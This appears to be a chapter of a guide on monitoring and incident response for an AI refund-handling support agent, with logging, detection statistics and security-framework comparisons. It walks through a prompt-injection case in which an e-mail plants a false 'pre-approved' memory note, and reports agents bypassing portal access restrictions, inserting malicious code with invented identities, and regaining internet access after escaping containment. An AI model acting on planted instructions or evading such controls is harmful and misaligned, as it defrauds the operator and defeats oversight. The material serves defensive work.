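A release test covers only the e-mails that testers thought of. Once the support agent is live, it answers whatever arrives, 1,000 e-mails a day, and at the assumed rates about four a month lead to a fraudulent refund. The shop needs a way to detect these cases and a plan for responding to them. Security teams have monitored computers and responded to break-ins for decades, but much about how to do this for AI systems is still unsettled.

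### What practitioners say is missing

Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, collected the open problems. NIST published their report in March 2026 as AI 800-4. CAISI held three workshops in April and May 2025 with staff from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 outside experts, and the researchers also reviewed 87 papers. They sorted what they found into six kinds of monitoring, which for the shop might mean these questions:

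| Category | A question for the shop |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the agent still refund what the policy allows? |
| Operational | Do replies go out on time? |
| Human factors | Do customers understand the replies? |
| Security | Is anybody tricking the agent? |
| Compliance | Does the agent's use of customer data follow the law? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the agent treat some groups of customers worse than others? |

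Three of the problems arise because the systems vary and change. Results differ between runs, yet one participant said that people "in fact, ignored" the uncertainty in their measurements. Suppliers release new features faster than companies can arrange to monitor them, and human reviewers can't keep up as use grows. Participants also found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected", so a company can buy a monitoring product and receive an alert without knowing who should act on it.

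The report documents these problems but doesn't solve them. Its literature review stopped in June 2025 and so predates most of the agents that companies now use. In March, NIST used *New Report*, a summary on its website, to invite comments on how best to support people who monitor AI systems, so detailed official instructions may not come soon.

### What to log

An investigator should be able to reconstruct a harmful action from the log alone, because running the agent again may give a different result. *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, recommends keeping the model's raw output for this reason. It also lists the user's identity, the prompt, the model version, the retrieved documents and the tool calls as items to log. Goli (2026), in *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer About Every AI*, adds the reason the software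 allowed the action. The code that enforces the rules should record this reason, because the model's own explanation may be wrong.

For one refund at the shop, the complete record might look like this:

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Case and time | Case 48213, Thursday, 10:41:07 |
| Identity | The agent's own account, acting for the customer who wrote |
| Model and settings | The full version identifier that the supplier returned; reasoning effort |
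| Instructions | Version 14 |
| Material the model read | The e-mail, the order record, and a memory note that came from Monday's e-mail |
| Raw output | The exact text, before any filter changed it |
| Tool call and arguments | Refund, order 7719, $180 |
| Policy decision | Allowed under rule version 6: order 12 days old, amount under $200, daily total $1,940 |
| Approval | Employee 12, four seconds after the request appeared |

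From this record, an investigator can see that Monday's e-mail planted a note in the agent's memory saying refunds for this customer were "pre-approved", that the software had no rule against the payment, and that the employee approved it too quickly to have read the order. If the record did not include the note's source, the investigator would see only that the agent relied on its own memory.

The agent shouldn't be able to edit its own log. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists monitoring logs among the things an attacker can poison, and abuse of logs by insiders as a separate risk.

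### Privacy, cost and standards

A log this complete contains private data. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a travel agent that books a flight correctly while its logging software saves the customer's card number and security code in plain text. The shop should remove card numbers before anything reaches the log and restrict who can read the rest.

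How long to keep the log is harder to decide. Goli describes an OpenAI agent that got around access restrictions on an Australian government portal on 18 June 2026 and read non-public files. Services Australia, the agency concerned, did not hear of it until 10 September, 84 days later. A company that deleted its logs after a month would have had no record of the incident left in them by then. According to *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), Uber keeps the records of its employees' AI agents for 13 months, and only security staff can read them. The shop could keep the full text for six months and the other fields for longer, if its lawyers agree.

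Storing the logs costs little at this scale. If each conversation produces 400 kilobytes of text, 20,000 conversations a month take up 8 gigabytes. Reading the logs costs more, whether a person or a model does it.

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, defines common names for the records that programs produce, so that one tool can read logs from many suppliers. A trace follows one case from beginning to end and consists of spans, each of which covers one operation, such as a model call. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* recommend recording the model's name and the number of tokens, but make the most useful part, the messages themselves, opt-in. This default protects privacy, but a company that never changes it may find after an incident that it recorded the length of a malicious e-mail and none of the text. OpenTelemetry's *GenAI Util*, a Python library, can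 record no content, or record it in spans, in separate events or in both.

The conventions' field names are still changing. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved its generative AI conventions to their own repository in June 2026, still marked them "Development", and had made no official release from it by 21 August. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists what each earlier version added, including details of tool calls, evaluation results and document retrieval. One version also renamed the field for the model's supplier. An alert rule that searches for the old name would match nothing and give no error, so the shop should choose one version of the conventions and test its alert rules after every upgrade. The conventions are still worth adopting because the alternative is a private format that no other tool can read.

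### Rules, charts, judges and people

Fixed rules are ordinary code that searches the log for a known pattern. The shop could have rules for a refund on an order older than 30 days, three refunds to one customer in a month, or any attempt to call the deleted export tool. Such rules cost almost nothing to run and give the same answer every time. Uber uses such patterns to find passwords and access keys in the text that employees are about to send to programming agents. Li and colleagues report that 206 of the 212 different strings flagged this way were real credentials, but they don't report how many credentials were missed. Rules also miss harmful cases that look normal, such as a fraudulent refund for one kettle, which breaks none of the shop's rules.

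A control chart looks for changes in a total. The agent normally requests about 40 refunds in 1,000 e-mails a day, or 4%. If e-mails are independent, the standard deviation of the daily count is √(1,000 × 0.04 × 0.96), or about 6.2. The usual alarm limit is three standard deviations above the average:

40 + 3 × 6.2 = 58.6

An alarm set at 59 or more refund requests a day would go off by chance less than once a year. Fraud at the ordinary rate adds one refund every five days, too few for the chart to detect. But if a working e-mail spreads as in the worst scenario, the agent requests about 50 extra refunds a day, so the count reaches 90 on the first day.

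The chart has to count every refund the agent requests, including those the daily cap blocks. Legitimate refunds use about $2,000 of the $3,000 cap, which leaves room for only five fraudulent refunds of $200. If the chart counted only paid refunds, the daily count would rise from 40 to about 45, too small an increase to trigger an alarm.

Drift is often too slow for a daily limit. A cumulative chart adds up small excesses instead. If *x* is today's count, the running total *S* becomes

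*S*new = max(0, *S*old + *x* − 43)

and the shop investigates when *S* passes 31. Suppose the average rises from 40 refunds a day to 46. The daily chart takes about 30 working days on average to raise an alarm, and the cumulative chart takes about 11.

Neither chart shows which refunds were wrong or why the number rose, so a faulty batch of kettles looks the same as a fraud. Real sales also vary more than coin tosses, so the shop should set its limits from its own history. Zhang and colleagues suggest also tracking the mix of requests. When the shop starts selling abroad, that would show the new questions about customs duties before anybody has counted the wrong answers.

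A model-based judge can read each conversation and compare the customer's story with the order record, which neither a chart nor a simple rule can do. Uber's detector, which works this way, cost $0.024 per task in a benchmark. At that price, reading all 20,000 of the shop's conversations would cost $480 a month, more than half the expected fraud loss of $800. The judge also makes errors, sometimes on the same e-mails that deceive the agent.

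People can recognise problems that nobody specified, but they can't read everything. If an employee reads 200 conversations chosen at random, there is only about a 4% chance that the sample includes any of the month's four successful frauds. Choosing the 200 at random from the roughly 800 conversations that ended in a refund raises the chance to about 68%. Random samples from all conversations are still useful for finding common faults. If 3% of replies promise something the policy doesn't allow, 200 conversations will contain about six of them.

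The shop can test how much human review to pay for. *READY or Not* (2026) proposes a method that measures an agent's reliability and cost under several policies for human oversight, selects the cheapest policy that meets a set target, and checks it on cases held back for that purpose. The shop could use the same method to compare reading none, a quarter or all of its refund cases.

### Why most alerts are false

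Suppose the shop buys a detector that recognises 90% of successful attacks (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 1% of all other conversations. In a month with 20,000 conversations and four successful attacks, it will produce

- 4 × 0.90 = 3.6 real alerts
- 19,996 × 0.01 = 200 false alerts

Of about 204 alerts, fewer than four are real, or 1.8%. The detector is accurate, but successful attacks are so rare that even a small error rate on the other conversations swamps them. In general, if *b* is the share of conversations with a successful attack, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false-positive rate,

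share of alerts that are real = *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

Raising the sensitivity to 100% would add 0.4 real alerts a month and leave the 200 false ones. For half the alerts to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 5,600. A vendor that quotes only the share of attacks its product catches omits the false-positive rate, which matters most to the person reading the alerts.

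Checking 204 alerts at five minutes each takes 17 hours, which costs $510 at $30 an hour. If staff find the 3.6 frauds during the one-day delay before the money leaves, they save $720. The checks are therefore barely worth doing, and only if staff read the later alerts as carefully as the first.

The shop can improve this a lot by sending an alert only when the agent does something costly. About 800 honest conversations a month end in a refund, and so do all four successful frauds. If the detector checks only conversations that end in a refund, it gives 8 false alerts and 3.6 real ones. Nearly a third of the alerts are now real, and reading them all takes about an hour. The shop loses no additional money to fraud, because an attempt that doesn't end in a refund costs it nothing.

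The false-positive rate may be higher among refund requests, because an honest complaint about a broken kettle looks more like a dishonest one than a question about opening hours does. If the rate were 5%, there would be 40 false alerts and 8% of all alerts would be real, but there would still be far fewer to read than 204.

The calculation also treats the month's other 196 attacks as ordinary conversations. A detector that responds to any attack, successful or not, would also flag about 176 of them. Those alerts are correct but not urgent, so the shop can chart them weekly. A sudden rise would suggest that somebody is refining an attack.

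The export tool doesn't have this problem. The shop has deleted it, so no legitimate case involves calling it, and every attempt to call it should trigger an immediate alert.

### Endpoint detection for AI agents

Companies already run endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on laptops and servers. It records what programs do, flags suspicious behaviour and lets a security team isolate the machine. Zhang and colleagues propose something similar for applications built on language models. They argue that testers can look only for attacks they have imagined, that a guardrail checks a single input or output rather than the whole case, and that no model is perfectly trained. A company should therefore treat failures as a normal part of operation and monitor for them.

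Zhang and colleagues list what to record for each of 14 kinds of threat, from prompt injection to misinformation. Some of their suggestions would take little work and suit the shop. It could put a made-up phrase in a test customer's records and search for it in replies to other customers, to detect data leaking between them. It could also measure how soon staff reverse the agent's actions, since quick reversals suggest frequent mistakes.

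The paper presents an argument but no measurements. It makes a good case for keeping records but doesn't show that the detectors would work together. If the shop ran 30 signals, each with an independent false-positive rate of 1%, about 26% of harmless conversations would set off at least one, or about 5,200 a month. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge part of the difficulty: legitimate instructions can look just like malicious ones, using a model for inspection slows the system, and customers can't see inside a supplier's closed model.

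Uber's system provides the best measurements of this approach. When Li and colleagues wrote about it, the system had run for more than ten months and covered over 7,200 computers and 10,000 agent sessions a day. Every hour, a program on each computer collects the prompts, the agent's reasoning and the tool calls. A model that is cheap to run discards what is clearly harmless, and a stronger model investigates the rest with access to company policies and the tools' source code.

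On the team's own benchmark, the system caught 28 of 42 attacks and wrongly flagged none of 260 harmless tasks. Three rival detectors each caught between 8 and 17 attacks and wrongly flagged between 30 and 40 harmless tasks. Despite this large difference, the system could still produce many false alarms in practice. By the rule of three, no errors in 260 tasks is compatible with a false-positive rate of about 1.2%, which would give the shop 230 false alerts a month. On AgentDojo, the system caught all 38 attacks but wrongly flagged 3 of 55 harmless tasks, a rate that would give the shop about 1,100 false alerts a month.

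In daily use at Uber, analysts judged 34% of alerts to be real problems and 49% to be false. The other 17% correctly detected activity that wasn't malicious, mostly by the company's own security testers. These proportions are much better than the shop's 1.8%, largely because the most frequent problem, employees exposing passwords and keys, was common. The paper's two detailed accounts of attacks on agents describe exercises. Nobody knows how many real attacks the system missed, so its sensitivity in use is unknown.

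Uber also found that alerts often came too late, after a credential had left the company, so it added the pattern check that blocks credentials before they reach the agent. The shop's one-day delay on refunds similarly gives a slow detector time to raise an alert before the money is paid.

Endpoint software can also look for agents missing from the inventory. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) tested four detectors on 12 agents and 9 harmless workloads. The paper's own tool found every agent in most runs and flagged no harmless workload, while detectors based on behaviour missed an agent that ran its model locally. Because there were so few cases, the lower end of the 95% interval for the best tool's detection rate is about 74%. The test covered unapproved agents and didn't measure how well such tools would detect an attack on an approved one.

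The measured results therefore support using this kind of monitoring to find leaked credentials and perhaps unlisted agents. For attacks like refund fraud, the evidence so far comes from benchmarks and exercises.

### From alert to repair

Suppose the shop's chart shows 60 refund requests by 11 a.m., and a dozen of the e-mails contain the same odd paragraph. The shop would respond much as it would to an ordinary computer break-in, but with additions at almost every step.

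| Step | Ordinary break-in | The support agent |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the action | Disconnect the computer | Switch off the refund tool; cancel refunds still in the one-day delay |
| Revoke credentials | Reset stolen passwords and keys | Cancel the tokens of every running copy of the agent |
| Preserve evidence | Copy disks and logs | Also copy memory, instructions, settings and raw outputs |
| Restore a safe service | Restore a backup | Let the agent only draft replies, or return to an earlier version |
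| Clean up | Remove the malicious program | Quarantine poisoned memory notes and documents |
| Reproduce the fault | Follow the recorded steps | Replay the case many times |
| Report | Tell the people and authorities affected | Also tell the model's supplier |
| Prevent a repeat | Patch and retest | Also add the e-mail to the regression suite |

Goli points out that a switch that halts the agent isn't enough, because actions may already be queued and the agent's credentials may still work. The person on duty needs permission to use the switch without asking anyone. The Coalition for Secure AI's sample plan gives one named person, the incident commander, the final say over taking a model offline. At the shop, a false alarm would delay a few dozen refunds for some hours, which is much less harmful than letting a fraud spread while waiting for a manager.

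The coalition's recommendation to copy the evidence before containing an incident is right only for steps that would destroy evidence. The shop should switch off the refund tool at once, since that destroys nothing. But clearing the agent's memory would erase the note that explains the fraud, so the shop should copy the memory first.

While engineers investigate, the agent can write drafts that employees check and send. Returning to an earlier version helps only if the weakness is new. The earlier version may also follow the instructions in the e-mail, so the shop should test this before switching. The coalition also suggests lowering a model's temperature as a temporary measure, but many current models no longer allow this, and a lower temperature could make a successful attack more reliable.

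Even after engineers have blocked Monday's e-mail, the note from it in the agent's memory will cause another refund whenever the agent reads it. The shop should find every note that came from a suspicious e-mail, move those notes where the agent can't read them, and recheck all refunds in which the agent used one. The shop can find these notes only because the log records where each note came from.

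To replay the e-mail, engineers need a test copy of the agent with the logged version, settings and memory. If the e-mail triggers a refund on one run in 50, 149 replays have a 95% chance of producing at least one refund and cost about $7.50. Even if none of them produces a refund, the payment record proves that the original refund happened. Engineers can run the same number of replays to test a repair.

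Engineers can replay the whole case or restart it from the logged text just before the refund. If the agent pays the refund in 2% of whole replays but 60% of restarts, the outcome depends mainly on an earlier choice, perhaps whether to look up its notes. Some teams will want an AI assistant to read the logs. The coalition warns that attackers can target such tools too, and the log contains the e-mail that fooled the agent. The assistant should therefore run in isolation, without access to the shop's systems.

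How quickly an organisation responds to an incident depends on whether anyone is monitoring the system. Goli describes a test at the UK AI Security Institute in which an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented identities to persuade the maintainer to accept it. Monitoring picked up unusual traffic through Tor, a network that hides the origin of data, and the team contained the incident within an hour. The Australian agency waited 84 days to be notified. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the institute was monitoring a test of hacking ability, while the other agent was researching medicine spending, the kind of ordinary work that most companies' agents do.

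### Guidance for incidents without an attacker

The coalition's framework is the most detailed of the current guides. It adapts NIST's general guidance on incident response, SP 800-61, and includes sample plans for prompt injection and poisoned memory. It also recommends quarterly practice exercises. Its long lists would serve a small company better as a checklist than as a plan. They include the model's confidence score, for example, although most providers don't return the probabilities needed to calculate one.

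Public bodies have published less detail. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) presents a conceptual framework for extending a company's existing incident response to AI. The framework covers wrong decisions and breakdowns as well as attacks. In June 2026, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang still listed incident response for language-model systems as an open problem.

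The Japanese guide is right to include ordinary mistakes. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) cites an analysis of 169 AI incidents reported in the media between 1988 and 2021, 95% of which involved no attacker. Those cases predate today's agents, and victims may not publicise attacks, so the current share could be quite different. At the shop, though, honest mistakes could cost $3,960 a month, nearly five times the expected loss from fraud.

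When the tool makes a mistake without an attacker's involvement, there is no suspicious e-mail or stolen password to find. The shop is more likely to discover the mistake when a customer complains or the accounts don't balance. Staff should therefore report complaints and accounting discrepancies to the person who receives the security alerts. The response is shorter because there is nobody to lock out, but the shop still needs to stop the tool, keep the log and replay the case.

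### Reporting incidents and flaws

An incident is something that happened, such as a refund paid to a fraudster. A flaw is a weakness that could cause an incident, and the shop may find it in a test before anybody exploits it. Participants in NIST's workshops were unsure where to report bad behaviour by a model, as opposed to a conventional security hole. Rao and colleagues say the term "AI incident" has no settled definition.

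The model's supplier is usually the most useful recipient of a report, since it may be able to protect every customer. If the shop reports only that "this e-mail makes the agent pay refunds", the supplier may try the e-mail twice, see no refund and close the case. The shop should send the exact text with personal details removed, the model version, the settings, the date, which safeguards were on, and the number of refunds and runs, such as 3 refunds in 149 runs.

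Legal duties depend mostly on the harm. If customer records leak, data-protection law applies whether an AI agent or a lost laptop caused the leak. The coalition notes that all 50 US states have breach notification laws and that several EU laws set strict deadlines, so the shop needs legal advice before an incident. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, explains that the EU AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. That requirement probably won't cover the shop's agent.

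Public incident databases let companies learn from each other's failures. The OECD, the Partnership on AI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology each run one, but Rao and colleagues report that the databases use different criteria and that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. Small failures, such as four fraudulent kettle refunds a month, will not make the news, and companies have little incentive to publish their failures. The databases are therefore a poor basis for estimating how often agents fail, though testers can use them as a good source of ideas for attacks.

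The shop then adds the e-mail and several rewordings to its regression suite, and records how many runs each test needs. At 149 runs per version and 5 cents per run, testing ten versions of the e-mail costs about $75 each time. If that is too expensive, the shop can do fewer runs after small edits and the full number when the model changes. It should also test the detector on the same cases, because a chart that raised the alarm at 60 requests would not have raised it if the fraudster had stopped at 15.

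## How established security and risk frameworks compare

A large customer, an insurer or an auditor may ask the shop which security framework it follows. Most of the shop's work on its support agent, from the list of permissions to the incident plan, has a counterpart in at least one published framework. Some frameworks are law and others are advice, and they vary widely in how much detail they give. Hardly any cover systems that give different results on different runs.

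### What each kind of framework does

An outcome list describes what a company should achieve and leaves the method open. The best known is NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 (CSF), which is voluntary for companies. Its 106 outcomes fall under six functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. Under outcome PR.AA-05, for example, the organisation defines, enforces and reviews access permissions according to least privilege. Deleting the export tool is one of many measures that help to achieve this.

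A control catalogue is more specific. NIST's SP 800-53 contains more than 1,000 controls and enhancements, many with blanks for the organisation to fill in. In control CA-8, for example, the organisation chooses which systems to penetration-test and how often. US federal agencies must apply a baseline set of controls, which is larger for systems whose failure would do more harm. Companies can use the catalogue voluntarily. The shop's morning script is a form of control SI-6, which calls for regular checks that security functions work, an alert when one fails, and a response such as shutting the system down.

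A management system standard covers how a company assigns responsibility, assesses risks, audits itself and corrects mistakes. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC publish one for information security (ISO/IEC 27001) and one for AI (ISO/IEC 42001). Each has an annex of controls, and a company may omit a control if it can justify doing so. Independent auditors can certify a company against either standard.

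NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) describes a process for finding and reducing the risks of AI, including harms that security standards don't cover, such as unfair treatment. Its four functions are Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. ISO/IEC 23894 adapts a general risk management standard to AI. Both are guidance, so a company can't get a certificate for following them. NIST is revising the AI RMF, according to a footnote in the draft Cyber AI Profile by Megas and colleagues.

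Threat lists describe what can go wrong. OWASP's 2025 list of ten risks for language-model applications begins with prompt injection and includes "excessive agency", which means giving a model more functions, permissions or independence than its task needs. OWASP added a separate list for agents in December 2025. ATLAS, from the US non-profit MITRE, catalogues attackers' techniques against AI, with real cases and countermeasures. These lists are useful for writing a threat model, but they don't provide a process for managing the risks.

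The EU AI Act is a law that requires high-risk systems to have risk management throughout their life (Article 9), suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15), and monitoring after they are on the market (Article 72). After a postponement, these requirements start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The shop's agent is probably not high-risk. But if the shop sells in the EU, its customers must be able to tell that they are dealing with an AI system, a duty that has applied since August 2026.

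### The shop's tasks in each framework

In this table, "required" means binding on those the framework covers: federal agencies for SP 800-53 (depending on the baseline), certified companies for the two management standards, and mostly providers of high-risk systems for the AI Act. "Suggested" means guidance or an optional control.

| Task | CSF 2.0 | SP 800-53 | ISO/IEC 27001 and 42001 | AI RMF and ISO/IEC 23894 | OWASP and ATLAS | EU AI Act |
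|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List systems and their parts | Suggested: ID.AM-02 | Required: CM-8 | Required: 27001 A.5.9, 42001 A.4.2 | Suggested: GOVERN 1.6 | Suggested: AML.M0023 | Required for each system: Art. 11 |
| Decide how much risk to accept | Suggested: GV.RM-02 | Required: PM-28 | Required: 27001 6.1.2, 42001 6.1.1 | Suggested: MAP 1.5, 23894 6.3.4 | Absent | Required: Art. 9(5) |
| State the limit as a number | Suggested in an example for GV.RM-02 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Required: Art. 9(8) |
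| Repeat tests and report a failure rate | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partly suggested: MEASURE | Absent | Absent |
| Test by attacking | Suggested: ID.IM-02 | Required for high-impact systems: CA-8 | Required as security testing: 27001 A.8.29 | Suggested: MEASURE 2.7 | Suggested: LLM01 | Required for the most capable general-purpose models: Art. 55 |
| Limit permissions | Suggested: PR.AA-05 | Required: AC-6 | Required: 27001 A.5.15 | Absent | Suggested: LLM06, AML.M0028 | Absent |
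| Check model output before it triggers an action | Absent | Suggested: SI-15 | Absent | Absent | Suggested: LLM05, AML.M0030 | Human override only: Art. 14 |
| Reassess or retest after a change | Suggested: ID.RA-07 | Required: CM-4 | Required: 27001 8.2, 42001 8.2 | Suggested: MANAGE 4.1 | Absent | Required after a substantial modification: Art. 43(4) |
| Monitor behaviour in use | Suggested: DE.CM-09 | Required: SI-4 | Required: 27001 A.8.16, 42001 A.6.2.6 | Suggested: MEASURE 2.4, 23894 6.6 | Suggested: AML.M0024 | Required: Arts. 26 and 72 |
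| Respond to incidents | Suggested: RS.MA-01 | Required: IR-4 | Required: 27001 A.5.26 | Suggested: MANAGE 2.3 | Absent | Reporting required: Art. 73 |

The frameworks cover repeated testing less than any other topic in the table. The AI RMF comes closest, because it recommends reporting measures of uncertainty with test results, but it doesn't mention running the same test several times. ISO/IEC 27001 requires security testing before release but doesn't specify how much, so an auditor would probably accept a single test in which the tester sent one fraudulent e-mail and recorded a refusal.

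Nearly all the frameworks call for a company to decide how much risk it will accept, but most would let the shop write only "we have a low tolerance for refund fraud", which a tester can't compare with a failure rate of 2%. The AI Act goes furthest, because Article 9(8) requires providers of high-risk systems to test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance. The shop's limit of 2.5% would be such a threshold. But the Act lets the provider choose the threshold and doesn't specify a sample size. A provider that measured 2% in 300 tests could therefore report a pass against the same limit, although the shop found that result inconclusive.

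Both ISO standards require a new risk assessment when "significant changes" are proposed or occur. An engineer can often judge the significance of a change to ordinary software by reading the changed code, but nobody can judge a new model that way. The requirement also depends on someone knowing that a change has happened. When Anthropic's servers were misrouting requests in August 2025, its customers had no announced change to assess. A company that follows the standards fully therefore still needs a way to detect unannounced changes, such as the nightly check with ambiguous e-mails.

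The frameworks cover monitoring well, but they differ in what they monitor. SI-4 in SP 800-53 mainly covers attacks and unauthorised connections, so a company could comply with it without noticing that its AI agent had started refusing honest customers. ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI RMF include the AI system's performance. Neither specifies a false-alarm rate, although staff will soon stop reading alerts if too many are false.

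### What the draft Cyber AI Profile adds

A CSF profile applies the framework's outcomes to one field. The draft by Megas and colleagues notes what is different for AI in each of the 106 outcomes, with separate columns for securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. It gives each outcome a proposed priority from 1 (high) to 3 (foundational). Three entries directly address systems that vary and change.

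Under outcome ID.RA-07, the organisation manages changes and assesses their effect on risk. The draft adds that even small changes to an AI system may bring unforeseeable risks, and that it may be impossible to predict a change's effect without making it and testing the result. This is hard to reconcile with control CM-4, which the draft lists beside the outcome, because CM-4 calls for analysing a change's effects before making it. The shop can satisfy both by making the change in its test copy first. SP 800-53 covers this in enhancement CM-4(1), but the draft doesn't cite it.

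The draft's entry on secure development (PR.PS-06) lists repeatability as something to consider when judging an AI system's performance, along with bias towards certain inputs and plans for uncertain output. This is the closest the draft comes to covering repeated trials, and the entry gives no number of runs. The column on AI used for defence has better advice, which is to run prompt tests and adversarial tests and to block deployment if safety or quality drops. The shop should follow this advice even though its agent doesn't defend a network.

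**Data in use (PR.DS-10).** The draft compares two search services. One sends SQL queries to a database, so engineers can tightly control what it returns. The other uses AI to search by meaning, which makes it harder to control what it shares. The shop's look-up tool is of the first type and returns only the sender's orders. Suppose the shop wanted the agent to find similar past complaints as well. If a customer complained about a broken kettle, a search by meaning could return another customer's complaint about a broken kettle, including that customer's name and address. Ordinary code would have to remove the personal details, or restrict the search to one customer, before any results reached the model.

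The draft is less convincing on security tests and exercises (ID.IM-02). It mentions AI red teaming in its general notes, but its column on securing AI systems gives this outcome the lowest of three priorities and adds only that "standard cybersecurity practices apply". Standard practice is to try an attack and record whether it worked, but CAISI's experiment with 25 attempts showed how misleading a single try can be.

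### Where the drafts stand, and why "AI" became "SI"

NIST issued the profile as a preliminary draft on 16 December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026, according to its publication record. It planned to release a fuller public draft during 2026 and held three more working sessions in April and May, but its project page, *Cyber AI Profile*, still lists the status as "Reviewing Comments" and offers only the December 2025 text. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) lists the profile's stability over time and requests for use cases among the main themes of a January discussion. The draft states that significant changes are possible, so the shop can use it as a checklist now but would be unwise to write the AI notes on its outcomes into a contract.

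A companion project will adapt SP 800-53 to AI through control overlays, each of which selects controls from the catalogue and adjusts them for one kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* proposes five overlays, for language-model assistants, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents, and developers. The newest text on the project page, an annotated outline from January 2026, covers predictive models, such as one that scores transactions for fraud. The single-agent overlay would suit the shop best, but it has only a description and no draft controls.

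Until that overlay appears, the shop can write a short one of its own by filling in the blanks and adding what is missing:

- CA-8 (penetration testing): after every change of model, with at least 120 independent fraud stories and the number of successes reported.
- CM-8 (inventory): include the model version, instructions, memory and tools.
- AU-3 (content of log records): include the model's raw output and the source of each memory note.
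- AC-6 (least privilege): no tool that can return more than one customer's records.

NIST renamed the overlay project from COSAiS (Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems) to COSIS on 20 October 2026. An executive order of 29 September directs US departments and agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" where they used to write "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The order changed only the terminology, so even a modest fraud-scoring model is now "predictive SI" in these documents. Older publications keep their names, so the December draft is still titled the Cyber AI Profile, although the name on its web page is now the Cyber SI Profile. CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). A search for US guidance therefore needs to include both terms.

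### Extend the frameworks or replace them?

Most official guidance is based on the view that existing frameworks need only additions. Megas and colleagues write that their profile is "not meant to replace existing frameworks". In their draft, 43 of the 85 outcomes under Govern, Identify, Protect and Detect have a note in the column on securing AI systems that standard practices apply. For about half the outcomes, then, they found little or nothing specific to AI in what a company should do to secure it. That count reflects their judgement, and the entry on security tests suggests that they were sometimes too quick to conclude that nothing new was needed.

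The NSA and CISA, the US signals intelligence and civilian cyber security agencies, took the same approach with NIST in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, and ties them to CSF outcomes throughout. One practice is to verify and strengthen containment before restarting an agent after an incident. OpenAI's experience supports this advice, because its test agents regained internet access on the day engineers finished rebuilding the service through which they had got out.

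The same document introduces a term that older frameworks lack, the "SI control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that compromise its operator's policies or security measures without being told to by the operator or an attacker. The break-in at Hugging Face fits this definition. A refund that the shop's agent pays because of a malicious e-mail doesn't, since an attacker directed it, so the shop needs both this category and the ordinary one. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports on a May meeting of more than 400 people that also considered malfunctions and unintended actions. One resulting plan again extends existing guidance, by updating SP 800-61, the guide to incident response.

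Banking regulators deliberately excluded generative and agentic AI from their April 2026 guidance on model risk. OCC (2026), from the regulator of US national banks, now fills this gap by giving examiners a framework for judging how banks use such systems, including in customer service. It has sections on human control, testing and performance monitoring, and one titled "Model Risk Management Extensions".

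The critics think much more is missing. Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, reviewed 105 studies of language models in web applications. They argue that the established frameworks were designed mainly for deterministic risks. In their view, the AI RMF and the ISO/IEC standards lack five things:

- checks on the meaning of inputs
- a separation between prompts and execution
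- control over the path from output to action
- rules for an agent's autonomy
- continuous monitoring after release

Their remedy is a series of layers around the model. In one layer, software treats all the model's output as untrusted data that can't trigger an operation until something else has verified it. The shop's refund tool already works roughly like this when it compares the order date with today's date.

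The table supports the critics most clearly on controls between a model's output and the action that follows. The CSF, both ISO management standards and the AI RMF have no clause on these. A company could hold both ISO certificates while its refund tool paid whatever amount the model wrote. Other documents do address the problem. SP 800-53 has a control for checking a program's output (SI-15), but no baseline includes it. OWASP lists improper output handling as a risk, and one ATLAS countermeasure is to restrict an agent's use of tools when it has read untrusted data. The Cyber AI Profile covers one important case, agents that run code, and recommends restricting or isolating that ability, requiring approval for it, or forbidding it (PR.PS-05). Engineers have therefore already written most of the guidance needed, but a manager working towards a certificate may never read it.

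The frameworks do include monitoring, contrary to what critics say. The AI RMF has outcomes for monitoring an AI system in production and for post-deployment plans, and ISO/IEC 42001 has a control for operation and monitoring. However, these clauses do not give a method. The complaint that OWASP gives limited treatment to manipulation through prompts is also odd, because prompt injection is the first item on the OWASP list that the survey uses to organise its own analysis.

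The frameworks only partly cover autonomy. OWASP's entry on excessive agency, the AI Act's article on human oversight and the OCC's section on human control all address it, but none specifies how much independence is acceptable at a given failure rate. The shop had to work that out when it chose $100 as the threshold for approval.

Singh and colleagues acknowledge that one author classified all 105 studies, that some of the studies were preprints, and that their conclusions depend on OWASP's 2025 list. They also did not test the layers they propose. They recommend extending the existing frameworks, so their disagreement with NIST is mostly about how large the extension should be.

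A better argument for replacing the framework is that its assessments are pass-or-fail, but this problem can also be fixed within the framework. An assessor using SP 800-53 records each part of a control as "satisfied" or "other than satisfied". That works for a spending cap but not for a guardrail that misses 10% of attacks, and still less for one that missed 10% last month and may miss 30% after the next model change. The shop can instead define the control as "fewer than 2.5% of fraud attempts succeed, with 95% confidence, on the version now in use". An assessor who knows some statistics can then mark it as satisfied or not.

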